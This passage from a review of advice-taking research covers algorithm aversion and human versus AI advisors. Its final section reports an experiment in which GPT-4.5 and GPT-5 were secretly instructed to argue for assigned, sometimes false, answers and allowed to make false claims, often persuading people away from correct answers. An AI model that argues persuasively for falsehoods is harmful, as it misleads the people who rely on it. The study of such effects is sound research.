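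There is another weakness, which matters for an advisor with a good record. Pescetelli and Yeung's rule treats a judge who is 80% sure, and then hears the advisor disagree, as giving the advisor a 20% chance of being right. This ignores what the judge already knows about the advisor. If the advisor is right 90% of the time and errs independently of the judge, the chance that the advisor is right in such a disagreement is:

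(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

The judge should conclude that the advisor is probably right and switch to the advisor's answer. A judge who held the disagreement against the advisor would lose trust in a good source because it had corrected a mistake.

### When judge and advisor make the same mistakes

The agreement rate is a fair guide to accuracy only if the judge and advisor err independently. People who read the same news or reason in the same way are often wrong together, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy by having the program choose each advisor's answer according to whether the participant's first answer was right. The advisors were again 80% or 60% accurate, and they agreed with the participant in either 80% or 60% of rounds.

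The table works out what each advisor's opinion was worth to a participant whose first answer was right 70% of the time.

| Advisor | Agreed when participant was right | Agreed when participant was wrong | Chance participant was right, after agreement | Chance participant was right, after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 93% | 50% | 81% | 25% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 79% | 17% | 92% | 38% |
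| Inaccurate, often agrees | 79% | 83% | 69% | 75% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 64% | 50% | 75% | 63% |

The inaccurate advisor often agreed with the participant, but her agreement made it slightly less likely that the participant was right, so it should have lowered the participant's confidence. The accurate advisor agreed less often and caught most of the participant's mistakes. Someone who always followed her would have been right 80% of the time instead of 70%.

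Without feedback, participants rated advisors more highly when they agreed more often, and the ratings showed no effect of accuracy. How far participants shifted their answers toward the advice also depended mainly on agreement, but accuracy had a smaller, borderline significant effect. This suggests that participants picked up something about accuracy that they did not report when asked. They could have used their own confidence as a clue, since people tend to be less sure when they are wrong, and the inaccurate advisors agreed with relatively more of the answers participants were unsure of.

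Feedback made accuracy the stronger influence on ratings, but it did not remove the effect of agreement. Even people who heard a tone after every wrong answer trusted an agreeable advisor more than an equally accurate one who contradicted them more often. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest confirmation bias as an explanation. If so, the bias here favours advice that matches the judge's own answer, while in Leong and Zaki's model it preserves the judge's existing opinion of the advisor.

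A simple tally of agreements could explain these results, without any role for confidence. A third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, was designed to isolate that role. All three advisors were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant equally often overall, but they differed in when they agreed. When the participant's first answer was right, the "bias-sharing" advisor agreed in 80% of the rounds where the participant was confident and 60% of those where the participant was unsure. The "anti-bias" advisor reversed these rates, and the "unbiased" one agreed 70% of the time in both cases. The anti-bias advisor was the most useful, because she agreed more often when the participant was unsure and needed support.

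With feedback, participants rated the anti-bias advisor highest and the bias-sharing advisor lowest. Without feedback, they rated the bias-sharing advisor highest, as the confidence account predicts, but she was reliably ahead of only the unbiased advisor, not the anti-bias one. The anti-bias advisor also scored slightly above the unbiased one, although the account predicts that she would score lowest. Confidence probably contributes to trust in an advisor, but the account doesn't fully explain these ratings.

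Without feedback, an advisor can seem wrong and lose reputation by correctly contradicting something the judge feels sure of, and can keep a good reputation by repeating the judge's mistakes. Checking the answers against an outside source helps prevent both.

### Choosing whom to ask

In all these experiments the program selected which advisor would speak. People normally choose their own advisors, and their choice affects what they can learn. Someone who drops an advisor after a few disagreements will never see whether the later advice was good, so an unfair early judgment can become permanent. Overrating an advisor is easier to correct if there is feedback, because the judge keeps consulting the advisor and sees the errors.

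Jaquiery's *Psychology of advisor choice*, which reports a partial replication of Pescetelli and Yeung's findings, also lets participants choose their advisor. Participants first get to know two advisors, such as one who is accurate and one who tends to agree, and then choose which to hear from. The tasks involve either boxes of dots or the dates of historical events. A choice made before the advice appears is a cleaner measure of reputation than how far participants shift their answers, because the shift also depends on the advice itself. An agreeable advisor mostly confirms a participant's answer, while a more critical one challenges it more often, so participants may shift by different amounts even if they trust both advisors equally.

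*Advice-taking in the Dates task* addresses the same problem differently. Participants answered 14 questions with each advisor. In each round, the advisor had an 80% chance of giving advice typical of their type. Otherwise, both advisors gave the same kind of advice, which neither agreed with the participant nor pointed to the correct answer. Any difference in how far participants moved their answers in those rounds must come from what they thought of the advisor. The drawback is that there were only about three such rounds for each advisor.

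A judge may also use signals unrelated to an advisor's past answers. Haran and Weisel (2025) argue in *Trust is a two way street* that advisors who trust others are more persuasive. This concerns whether the advisor means well, which the stock and dot experiments leave out, since a program that gives right answers at a fixed rate has no intentions for a judge to assess.

### What these experiments leave out

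The advisors in both Leong and Zaki's and Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments were computer programs with human faces or voices. This gave the researchers exact control over accuracy and agreement, but it meant that judge and advisor had no real relationship. The results show how people treat sources that look or sound human, and people may treat a doctor or colleague they know differently.

None of these advisors had a record good enough for trust in them to collapse. The best were wrong in a quarter or a fifth of rounds. An advisor who is right 75% of the time has only about a 6% chance of getting the first ten answers right, so participants usually saw an error before they had reason to trust the advisor very much. We therefore learn more from these experiments about how people tell mediocre advisors apart than about how they react when a source that has been right fifty times makes a mistake.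 The results of Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment also did not change detectably over the session, so it measured participants' settled opinions of the advisors rather than how those opinions developed.

The stakes were small as well. In Leong and Zaki's first experiment, participants who always followed the best estimate of the stock's trend would have been right about 60% of the time. They won or lost 10 cents on each prediction, so following the 50% advisor instead cost them about 2 cents a round. In their second and third experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung paid participants by the hour or gave them course credit. People with so little to lose may not keep an accurate count of an advisor's errors, and may forgive those errors more readily than they would if their savings or health were at risk.

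Participants also made their decisions seconds or minutes apart, and those who received feedback got it immediately. A patient may wait months to find out whether a doctor was right, or may never know. Leong and Zaki expect confirmation bias to be stronger in such cases, because slow and ambiguous feedback makes it easier to excuse an advisor. They did not test this, and a long delay could also make people forget the advisor's successes.

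Finally, the advice contained no reasons. Advisors in the dot experiments said only "it was on the left" or "on the right", sometimes adding how sure they were. Real advisors explain themselves, which can help a judge find an error without waiting for the outcome, but can also make a wrong advisor sound convincing.

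## Experiments comparing human and algorithmic advisors after an error

People may lose more trust in an algorithm than in a person after the same mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most drivers would dismiss the mistake if they had chosen the detour themselves, but many would lose confidence in a satellite navigation system that had chosen it for them.

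A fair judge would trust any advisor less after an error, so a loss of trust doesn't prove that people hold algorithms to a stricter standard than humans. To prove that, experiments must show that the algorithm loses more trust than its record and starting reputation can explain.

### The bet on a model or a person

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments. In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory each played a business school admissions officer. They read eight facts about a real former applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well the student had done, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts, using a fixed formula built on data from past students. It was far simpler than a current AI system. The researchers told participants that the model was sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful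 analysts".

The experimenters randomly divided participants into four groups. The human group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each. The model group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers. The fourth group made their own forecasts and also saw the model's, and the control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. Choosing the model meant using its forecasts for all ten students.

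The other studies changed parts of this design. All 206 participants in Study 2 saw both forecasters, under three pay rules. Studies 3a and 3b instead had 410 and 1,036 people online rank US states by the number of airline passengers who departed from them in 2011. Participants had ten practice rounds and then bet on a single forecast. Study 4 returned to the student task, but its 354 participants chose between the model and a participant from Study 1. Some of them had seen that person's practice forecasts.

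The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in every study. But in all four studies that varied whose forecasts people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Seeing the human's forecasts did not significantly reduce bets on the human.

The table compares people who saw both forecasters with people who had not seen the model's forecasts. The errors are average distances from the right answer during practice, measured in percentiles for students and ranks for states. The last two columns give the largest percentage-point fall in the share betting on the model that is consistent with the reported significance tests. The actual fall is at most a tenth smaller than that figure if between 30% and 70% of the people compared bet on the model.

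| Study | Model's error | Human's error | Largest fall, everyone who saw both | Largest fall, only those who saw the model do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (students, model or self) | 23.1 | 26.7 | 41 | 33 |
| 3a (airlines, model or self) | 4.3 | 8.5 | 13 | 10 |
| 3b (airlines, model or self) | 4.4 | 8.3 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 (students, model or another person) | 23.1 | 26.7 | 24 | 17 |

Across the five studies, 741 people saw both forecasters, and 610 of them saw the model do better. The last column matters most, because people who saw the human match or beat the model had a good reason to bet on the human. In Study 1, 29 of the 90 people who saw both forecasters were in this group, and leaving them out makes the fall noticeably smaller.

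The effect among people who saw the model do better was statistically significant in three of the four studies, but not in Study 3a (p = 0.11), which had only 92 such people. Dietvorst and colleagues had also found weaker results in similar earlier studies, and they ran Study 3b, a larger replication, to check that Study 3a's result was not due to chance. Study 3b confirmed the effect, but a fall of 12 points or less is far from a collapse.

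### Confidence, expectations and a close choice

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 in the group that had seen only the model. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 and 2.60, so the model was rated 0.34 points higher than participants rated themselves in the control group and 0.11 points lower in the other. When the two ratings are this close, a modest loss of confidence in the model can change many bets.

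Most people who were equally confident in both forecasters bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. Confidence ratings do not fully explain why seeing the model perform reduced bets on it, since this happened even among people who rated the two forecasters similarly. Participants also gave their ratings after betting, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

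Part of the fall in confidence was justified. Before seeing any forecasts, people in Study 1 expected the model to be within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, and themselves to be that close 37% of the time. The true rates in the paid rounds were about 18% for the model and 14% for people. People who had watched the model lowered their estimate for it to 28%, and people who had practised lowered their estimate for themselves to 27%. Both estimates moved closer to the true rates. Confidence in the model fell further, but it had also started further above the true rate.

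Study 3b shows the same pattern. The control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. The model actually got 6 right, and the participants got 2. People who had seen both forecasters expected 16 from the model and 9 from themselves, roughly half as many in each case. This measure shows no sign of a double standard, although confidence ratings in the same study fell only for the model.

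Participants who saw only the model's forecasts knew how often it missed but not how often they would miss themselves, so betting on themselves was a poor decision but not necessarily a biased one. Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts had less justification for it. In Study 1, they estimated that the model's forecasts would be within 5 percentiles of the correct answer 37% of the time and their own 32% of the time, yet they were among the least likely to bet on the model.

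Each participant in these experiments made one choice after a block of practice rounds. The results therefore cannot show whether trust fell sharply after the first bad forecast or declined gradually. They also cannot show whether trust recovered, because participants received no feedback in the paid rounds. The model also had no good record before its errors. In the student task, its forecasts missed by 23 percentiles on average, so participants learned that an advisor they had imagined to be good was mediocre.

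### Preferences before any error

People who have not seen an algorithm make mistakes often prefer its advice to a person's. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice and varied only its description. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses.

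People also gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 versus 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 versus 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than algorithmic advice, but people gave it about 11 points less.

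Another of their experiments, with 403 people, reused the airline task from Study 3a without the practice rounds. The share of people who chose the model was 88% when the alternative was another participant's forecast and 66% when it was their own. Part of the resistance to algorithms is therefore a preference for one's own judgment, which human advisors face too. This preference doesn't explain all of the resistance, because in Study 4 of Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen the model perform also turned to a stranger instead of the model.

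The two papers are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that the control groups in the 2015 experiments either preferred the model or had no clear preference. Those experiments show what happens after people see an algorithm's errors, although other researchers have often cited them as proof of a general distrust of algorithms. Logg and colleagues found one group that resisted algorithms from the start. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who received the same "algorithmic" advice.

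An advisor with a better starting reputation can also lose more trust from the same record. Suppose a judge expects an algorithm to be right 90% of the time and a person 70%, and holds each view as firmly as if it came from ten observations. Both advisors then get five answers right and five wrong. By the counting formula, the judge's expectation falls from 0.90 to 14/20, or 0.70, for the algorithm and from 0.70 to 12/20, or 0.60, for the person. The algorithm loses twice as much trust even though the judge treats both advisors alike.

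However, the judge in this example still ranks the algorithm first. A judge who treats both advisors equally can lose more trust in the algorithm, but would not rank the person higher when their records are the same, let alone when the algorithm's is better. The strongest evidence of bias in the 2015 experiments is therefore that people who had seen the model outperform the human still bet on the human.

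### One bad forecast in a series

A few experiments track trust from round to round. In *Understanding algorithm aversion*, Prahl and Van Swol (2017) gave people advice from either a human or an automated advisor on 14 forecasts in a scheduling task. The advice was bad in the seventh round. Participants did not use human advice more than automated advice overall, but after the bad round, use of automated advice fell significantly more than use of human advice.

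This design is closer to how an advisor loses a good reputation, because the mistake came after six rounds. If participants had started with the same expectations of both advisors and weighed their answers the same way, they would have lost equal trust in both. The difference implies that they either expected more of the automated advisor or took its mistake as a worse sign. But six rounds is a short record, and we can't tell from this result whether sixty would have protected trust in the automated advisor.

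In a later experiment for his dissertation, *Mortal Versus Machine*, Prahl (2018) replaced the advisor halfway through 20 forecasts. The new advisor was either the same kind as the old one, human or automated, or the other kind. People initially used an automated advisor more if it had replaced a human than if it had replaced another automated one. After bad advice, however, they used an automated advisor less if it had replaced a human. They also rated its advice lower in quality.

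Prahl's result suggests that people judge a new advisor partly by comparison with the old one. If a company replaces a human expert with software, staff may adopt the software readily at first and then lose trust in it after a mistake, so their early enthusiasm would be a poor guide to how much they trust it later.

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller got a different result in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023). Their participants managed a city's flood protection by forecasting a river's water level ten times, and lost money for every centimetre of error. Some were told their advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, but both groups received the same numbers. The first piece of advice was badly wrong and cost anyone who followed it 30% of their starting tokens. The other nine were good.

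The analysis included 87 of the 100 people recruited. The researchers compared how much the weight on advice changed from the first round to the second, when participants had just learned that the advice was bad. This change differed by only 0.007 between the algorithm and the expert, with a standard error of 0.137. The 95% confidence interval, about −0.26 to 0.28, includes large differences in either direction. The experiment found no extra aversion to the algorithm, but it was too small to rule it out.

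The weight participants placed on advice then recovered more for the algorithm than for the expert, rising by 0.28 more between the second round and the tenth. This difference was significant only at the 10% level, but after adjusting for participants' initial expectations, it grew to 0.32 and was significant at the 5% level. The comparison used 76 people and two single rounds, so the faster recovery is promising but needs a larger replication.

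Leffrang and colleagues' measure adds some uncertainty because it ignores whether participants moved toward or away from the advice. For someone who first forecasts 200 cm, sees advice of 240 cm and settles on 190 cm, the usual formula gives a weight of −0.25, but theirs gives 0.25, as if the person had partly followed the advice. If some participants deliberately moved away from an advisor they no longer trusted, this measure would have hidden part of their reaction.

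Several differences could explain why Prahl and Van Swol found a larger loss for the automated advisor and Leffrang and colleagues did not. In Leffrang and colleagues' flood task, the error came first, before participants had any experience that would lead them to trust the advisor. The screen also showed the advisor's average error over the last 34 periods, which could have persuaded participants that the first forecast was a rare failure. According to the counting formula, one mistake should matter little after a record that long. An organisation could easily show users such a record, but its effect is unknown because Leffrang and colleagues did not include a group without it.

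### Expecting machines to be perfect

People may react more harshly to errors by algorithms because they expect machines to work almost perfectly but expect humans to make occasional mistakes. They would then see a machine's error as a sign that it is broken. In terms of the earlier theory, they would treat a machine as either perfect or defective and a human as good or less good. Prahl describes this as the most comprehensive explanation researchers have proposed.

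Participants in Study 3b expected the model to do well but to be far from perfect. Even the control group thought it would miss 20 of the 50 states. A milder version of the explanation may still be right, since people expected the model to get far more answers exactly right than they would themselves, and so had more room for disappointment. Leffrang and colleagues' results also fit this version, because their participants had similar expectations of the algorithm and the expert, and the error did not clearly hurt the algorithm more than the expert. A proper test would raise or lower people's expectations of a machine before it made a mistake, which none of these experiments did.

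In 1986, the psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed that people may accept that a formula is more accurate on average but still prefer a human because a human might get a particular case exactly right. Dietvorst and colleagues found little support for this idea, since every group they asked thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. Among people in Study 3b who thought this, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

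### The size of the error

In the 2015 experiments, the human forecasters' average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task. This makes the preference for the human more striking, since people who simply punished larger errors more should have turned against the human forecasters. But it also means that the experiments compared reactions to a better and a worse forecaster, not reactions to the same mistake, so they do not isolate the effect of an error's size.

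People may be less likely to abandon an algorithm after it errs if it is much more accurate than the human. The share betting on the model fell less in the airline task, where its error was about half the human's, than in the student task, where their errors were closer in size. This is only suggestive, because the tasks also differed in their participants, payments and number of practice rounds. Dietvorst and colleagues assume that people would keep using a model that was accurate enough, but they did not determine how accurate it would have to be.

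People's reactions also depend on how large an error is tolerated. In Study 2, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth and others only for forecasts within 5. Participants under the lenient rule were less likely to bet on the model. They were about as confident in the model as participants under the other pay rules, but more confident in themselves (3.20 compared with 2.67). When a task seems easy, people may reject an algorithm because they think they can manage without it, whatever they think of it.

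### Whether an algorithm can learn

People may forgive a human's error because they expect the human to learn from it. An advisor that can't correct its mistakes will repeat an error when given the same problem, whereas past errors are a poor guide to the next answer of an advisor that does correct them. Someone who believes that people learn and algorithms don't could therefore reasonably lose more trust in the algorithm after both make the same mistake.

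Participants in the 2015 experiments believed that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. On a scale where 3 meant that the two were equal and 5 that the human was much better, they gave ratings between 3.7 and 3.9. They gave similar ratings for getting better with practice. The model was a fixed formula and could not learn, but the humans barely learned either. In Study 2, participants missed by an average of 29.1 percentiles during 15 practice rounds with feedback, and by 28.6 in the paid rounds that followed.

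These ratings show that the belief exists, but not that it causes people to abandon algorithms. An experiment by Berger and colleagues (2021) provides more direct evidence because, according to Leffrang and colleagues, people who saw an algorithm learn and improve over time relied on it more. But an algorithm that improves also gives better advice, so an experiment has to separate the effect of believing it can learn from the effect of the better advice. One way is to show two groups the same sequence of answers and tell only one group that the algorithm learns from its errors.

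If the explanation is right, an apology or a promise to improve would help restore trust in an algorithm only if people thought the algorithm could change. Whether users could see the change would also matter, because a corrected algorithm may look exactly like the one that made the mistake.

### Some control over the answer

People may also avoid an algorithm because they cannot step in when they think it is wrong. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey followed up the 2015 experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by letting people change a model's forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 participants estimated the percentiles of 20 high school students on a mathematics test, after all being told that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

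When participants had to use the model's estimates unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 estimates, 73% did. In an experiment with 1,040 people on the airline task, 47% chose the model when they could not change its estimates, and about 75% chose it in each of the other two groups.

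People were more likely to choose a model when they could adjust its estimates, even slightly. In a third experiment, 47% chose a model they could not change, compared with 71% when they could adjust its estimates by up to 10 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 2. On average, participants moved the estimates by less than the limit: 5 percentiles when allowed 10, and 1.3 when allowed 2.

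These results also suggest that all-or-nothing choices exaggerate people's distrust. A fourth group in the first experiment saw all the model's estimates and could use them however they liked. Their final answers differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who could not see its estimates. If the fourth group would otherwise have differed by 18.7 percentiles too, they closed 56% of the gap, which corresponds to a weight on advice of roughly 0.56. People who would not delegate the whole task to a model may still give its advice more weight than their own opinion.

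Participants in the first three experiments were told that the model was imperfect but did not see its mistakes before they chose. The fourth experiment, with 818 people, tested how they reacted to feedback. For the first ten estimates, some participants had to use the model's answers unchanged, some could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could change them freely. They rated their satisfaction with the process and their confidence in it, learned how large the average error had been, and rated the process again.

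Only the people who had to accept the model's answers unchanged became significantly less satisfied and less confident after learning the size of the error. Everyone then chose a method for ten more estimates. Of those who had been able to change the model's answers, 30% chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to. In every group, the most popular method was one that allowed changes.

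Control over the estimates may have preserved trust in the model in more than one way. People who had changed the estimates shared responsibility for the result, so they could not blame the model alone. They had also attempted the task themselves and could see how hard it was, whereas the others had only looked at the model's answers. Dietvorst and colleagues mention this second possibility, but their design does not separate it from the effect of control. A group that made its own estimates but could not change the model's would have helped to separate the two.

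Letting people change an algorithm's answers can make those answers worse. In the second round of the fourth experiment, people who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, about the same as the 18.2 of those who left it unchanged. The error was 20.3 for those who chose to change it freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgment. A tight limit therefore kept nearly all of the model's accuracy while still letting people adjust its answers. Such a limit would do more harm in work where people have information the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to computer forecasts improved accuracy but small ones did not.

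## Experiments with conversational AI advisors

The algorithms in those experiments gave a number without reasons. A conversational AI system gives reasons for its answer in ordinary language and responds to objections, so a judge can weigh its argument as well as its track record.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones, Julia Wong and colleagues tested how much an advisor's track record still matters. More than 900 people received advice across four experiments. The researchers registered their hypotheses before analysing the data.

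### Four conversations and a test

Judges first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. In an earlier test, 90 students got 47% of the questions right, and only 19% of the students got the hardest one right, so some questions had a tempting wrong answer.

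Each judge then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. A hidden instruction told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. The judges were told only that they would talk to "an advisor" who might not always be correct. In the first experiment, conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged 1.2 minutes. After each conversation, the judge answered the question again and, in the versions with feedback, saw the right answer.

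The advisor built its track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. The judge felt very sure about all four questions but had answered only two correctly. Whatever its record, the advisor agreed with the judge twice and disagreed twice.

The advisor always disagreed with the judge in the fifth conversation, so every judge had the chance to switch. Its answer did not depend on its record, and was right for about half the judges in Experiments 1, 2 and 4 and for none in Experiment 3. The switch rate therefore measures how much influence the record had, and a high rate doesn't mean the judges did well. In Experiment 1, 51% of judges answered the fifth question correctly before the conversation and 47% did afterwards.

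| Experiment | Judge's confidence before the fifth conversation | Switch rate after 4 of 4 right | After 2 of 4 right | After 0 of 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | 95% | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | 95% | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI advisor, with feedback | 90% | 90% | 55% | not tested |
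| 4, human advisor, with feedback | 90% | 51% | 45% | not tested |

### With feedback and without

The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the right answer after every conversation, and the advisor's record clearly affected them. The difference between the best and worst records was well beyond chance, but the differences between the mixed record and each of the other two were less certain (p = 0.09 and 0.08).

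Even after four errors out of four, 61% of judges switched to the advisor's answer. Some would have switched anyway, because they had little confidence in their first answer. Jones and colleagues assume that a judge with no confidence would switch half the time by chance and a fully confident one never would:

chance of switching = (1 − confidence) / 2

At the average confidence of 21%, the baseline is 40%. The advisor with a perfect record beat it by 55 percentage points and the one that was always wrong beat it by 21, so four errors removed about 60% of the advisor's influence. The baseline is an assumption, since no group answered the questions twice without advice.

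Following an advisor that had just been wrong four times may have been reasonable. By the same reasoning, a judge with 21% confidence thinks there is about a 60% chance that the first answer is right. On reputation alone, that judge should switch if the advisor's expected accuracy is above 60%. A judge who began by expecting 80% accuracy, as firmly as if that estimate came from ten observations, would expect 8/14, or 57%, after four errors. That is just below the 60% threshold, so judges who started out slightly more trusting would reasonably still switch.

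Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students and no feedback, and the effect of the advisor's record disappeared. The advisor that had always been wrong was as influential as the one that had always been right. When judges rated how often the advisor was wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the one with the perfect record 3.0 and each of the others 4.0, but this impression did not affect whether they switched.

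These two experiments made switching easy because the fifth question was always one the judge was unsure about. In Experiment 3, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one the judge had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advisor argued for the wrong answer. The chance baseline was below 3%. Jones and colleagues also assigned feedback at random, which rules out differences between the students in the first two experiments as an explanation.

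The results followed the same pattern. With feedback, 67% of judges gave up a correct answer to follow an advisor that had always been right, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. The 21% figure was not reliably above chance (p = 0.07), so confident judges who had seen the advisor fail were fairly well protected against its bad advice. Without feedback, the always-wrong advisor persuaded slightly more judges than the always-right one, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

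### One-line hints

Half the judges in Experiment 3 had no conversation with the advisor and saw only a single line stating which answer was correct, without reasons. Jones and colleagues wanted to know whether conversation lets an advisor build something like rapport, or whether judges only learn how reliable its answers are. If rapport matters, a good record should have a larger effect in conversation than with the one-line hint.

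Conversations were far more persuasive than hints overall, with switch rates of 42% and 17%. The hints' record also mattered when judges received feedback, as 25% switched after four correct hints and 6% after four wrong ones. In percentage points, the record had a larger effect in conversation, where the gap was 46 points compared with 19 for hints. The planned test used odds and found no reliable difference, although a perfect record multiplied the odds of switching by about 8 in conversation and 5 for hints. On a secondary measure, how far judges' confidence moved, the record had a slightly larger effect in conversation (p = 0.049).

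Most of the effect of the record therefore seems not to depend on rapport. The overall advantage of conversation is harder to interpret because the two versions also had different labels. The hints came from "the LLM Assistant", which the instructions described as experimental, while the conversations were with "an advisor".

### Human advisors

In Experiment 4, judges recruited online received advice either from GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, or from another participant. The human advisors got the same instructions as the model, including which answer to defend. About half the time, they had to argue against their own opinion. Judges were again told only about "an advisor", and all received feedback.

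The AI advisor's final switch rate was 90% with a perfect record and 55% with a mixed one. The human advisors' rates were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of a perfect record was larger for the AI advisor than for the human advisors, and this difference was statistically reliable (p = 0.002).

The human advisors may have gained little trust from their good records because they explained correct answers badly. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Even when they were defending the right answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, such as "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall", compared with 5% of the model's. A judge who learns that such an advisor was right may attribute that to luck. This comparison is therefore weak evidence about doctors or accountants, who can explain why they were right.

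After a mixed record, the AI advisor's switch rate also fell more than the human advisor's. It dropped from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last, while the human advisor's dropped from 50% to 45%. This resembles Prahl and Van Swol's result, in which bad advice hurt an automated advisor more than a human one, though here the AI advisor's rate also started much higher.

### Whether trust is only lost

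Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors starts high and is lost rather than gained. Judges in Experiment 2 followed the advisor about 90% of the time without having seen it proved right. In Experiment 4, the AI advisor's switch rate was already 83% in the first conversation and rose to 90% after four confirmed successes, an increase that chance could explain (p = 0.22).

A rate of 83% can't rise very far, however, and the first conversation was an unfair baseline. The advisors were defending the truth in 80% of the first conversations used for the comparison, but in only about half of the last ones. Defending the truth helped the advisors when judges were confident, as they were here. Jones and colleagues therefore made a second, unplanned comparison using only first conversations from the mixed group, where the claims were true about half the time. In this comparison, a perfect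 record raised the AI advisor's rate from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04). A version that used all the first conversations and adjusted for whether the claims were true gave a weaker result (p = 0.10).

Experiment 3 offers a better test, because the judges had firm opinions of their own and the switch rate had room to rise or fall. Without feedback, the average switch rate in conversation was 44%. Feedback showing a perfect record raised it to 67%, and feedback showing a record of errors lowered it to 21%. Trust thus rose as much as it fell, by 23 points in each case, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points for each change.

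The feedback also showed all the judges that two of their four confident answers were wrong, which could have made them more willing to switch answers regardless of what they thought of the advisor. If so, the true gain in trust is smaller than 23 points and the true loss is larger. Still, the claim that trust can only be lost seems to fit questions on which people start out willing to accept almost any advice, and to fit less well when they already hold an opinion.

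Changes in switch rate within each experiment are also hard to read as changes in trust. In Experiment 1, the always-wrong advisor's switch rate fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. It then rose to 61% in the fifth because the judges were much less sure about that question, not because they had regained trust in the advisor. In Experiment 3, the always-right advisor's switch rate without feedback climbed from 65% to 100% in the fourth conversation, which had only 18 disagreements, and then dropped to 38% on the hardest question.

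When GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 was assigned a false answer to defend, it gave in to the judge in 2% of first conversations and 13% of fifth ones. Judges who had disagreed with the model switched 8% of the time when it gave in, compared with 71% otherwise. Part of any late fall in the switch rate could therefore be due to weaker arguments rather than weaker trust. This did not affect Experiment 4, where GPT-5 never gave in.

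The judges' high initial trust may have developed over months of ordinary use of AI systems before the experiment. Many people already use such systems, and although judges in Experiment 4 were not told that they were talking to one, 94% of those who were recognised it. An experiment that takes place in one sitting can't separate trust built through earlier use from trust given without experience, but researchers could ask participants about their past use or compare regular users with people who have never used an AI assistant.

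The judges also had little reason to be careful, since Jones and colleagues did not pay them for correct answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking switched less often, but people who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability did not.

### Why judges did not learn without feedback

Earlier studies found that judges could tell good advisors from bad ones without feedback. The experiments by Jones and colleagues removed most of the clues those judges could have used.

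The advice on Yaniv and Kleinberger's history questions was a date with a range. An absurd date or a very wide range shows that the advisor knows little. An answer to a two-option question can't be absurd in the same way, and a fluent argument can make an unlikely answer sound reasonable.

Pescetelli and Yeung's judges could learn how reliable an advisor was from how often it agreed with them, which works if people are usually right when they are confident. In this experiment, half of the confident answers chosen for discussion were wrong. Every advisor also agreed with the judge exactly twice, so judges could not have told the perfect advisor from the useless one by counting agreements.

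The quality of the advisor's arguments was the main clue judges had left, and it affected their decisions at first. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, judges who disagreed with the advisor switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Judges whose advisor was always wrong resisted nearly half of its false arguments, but they still followed it in the fifth conversation.

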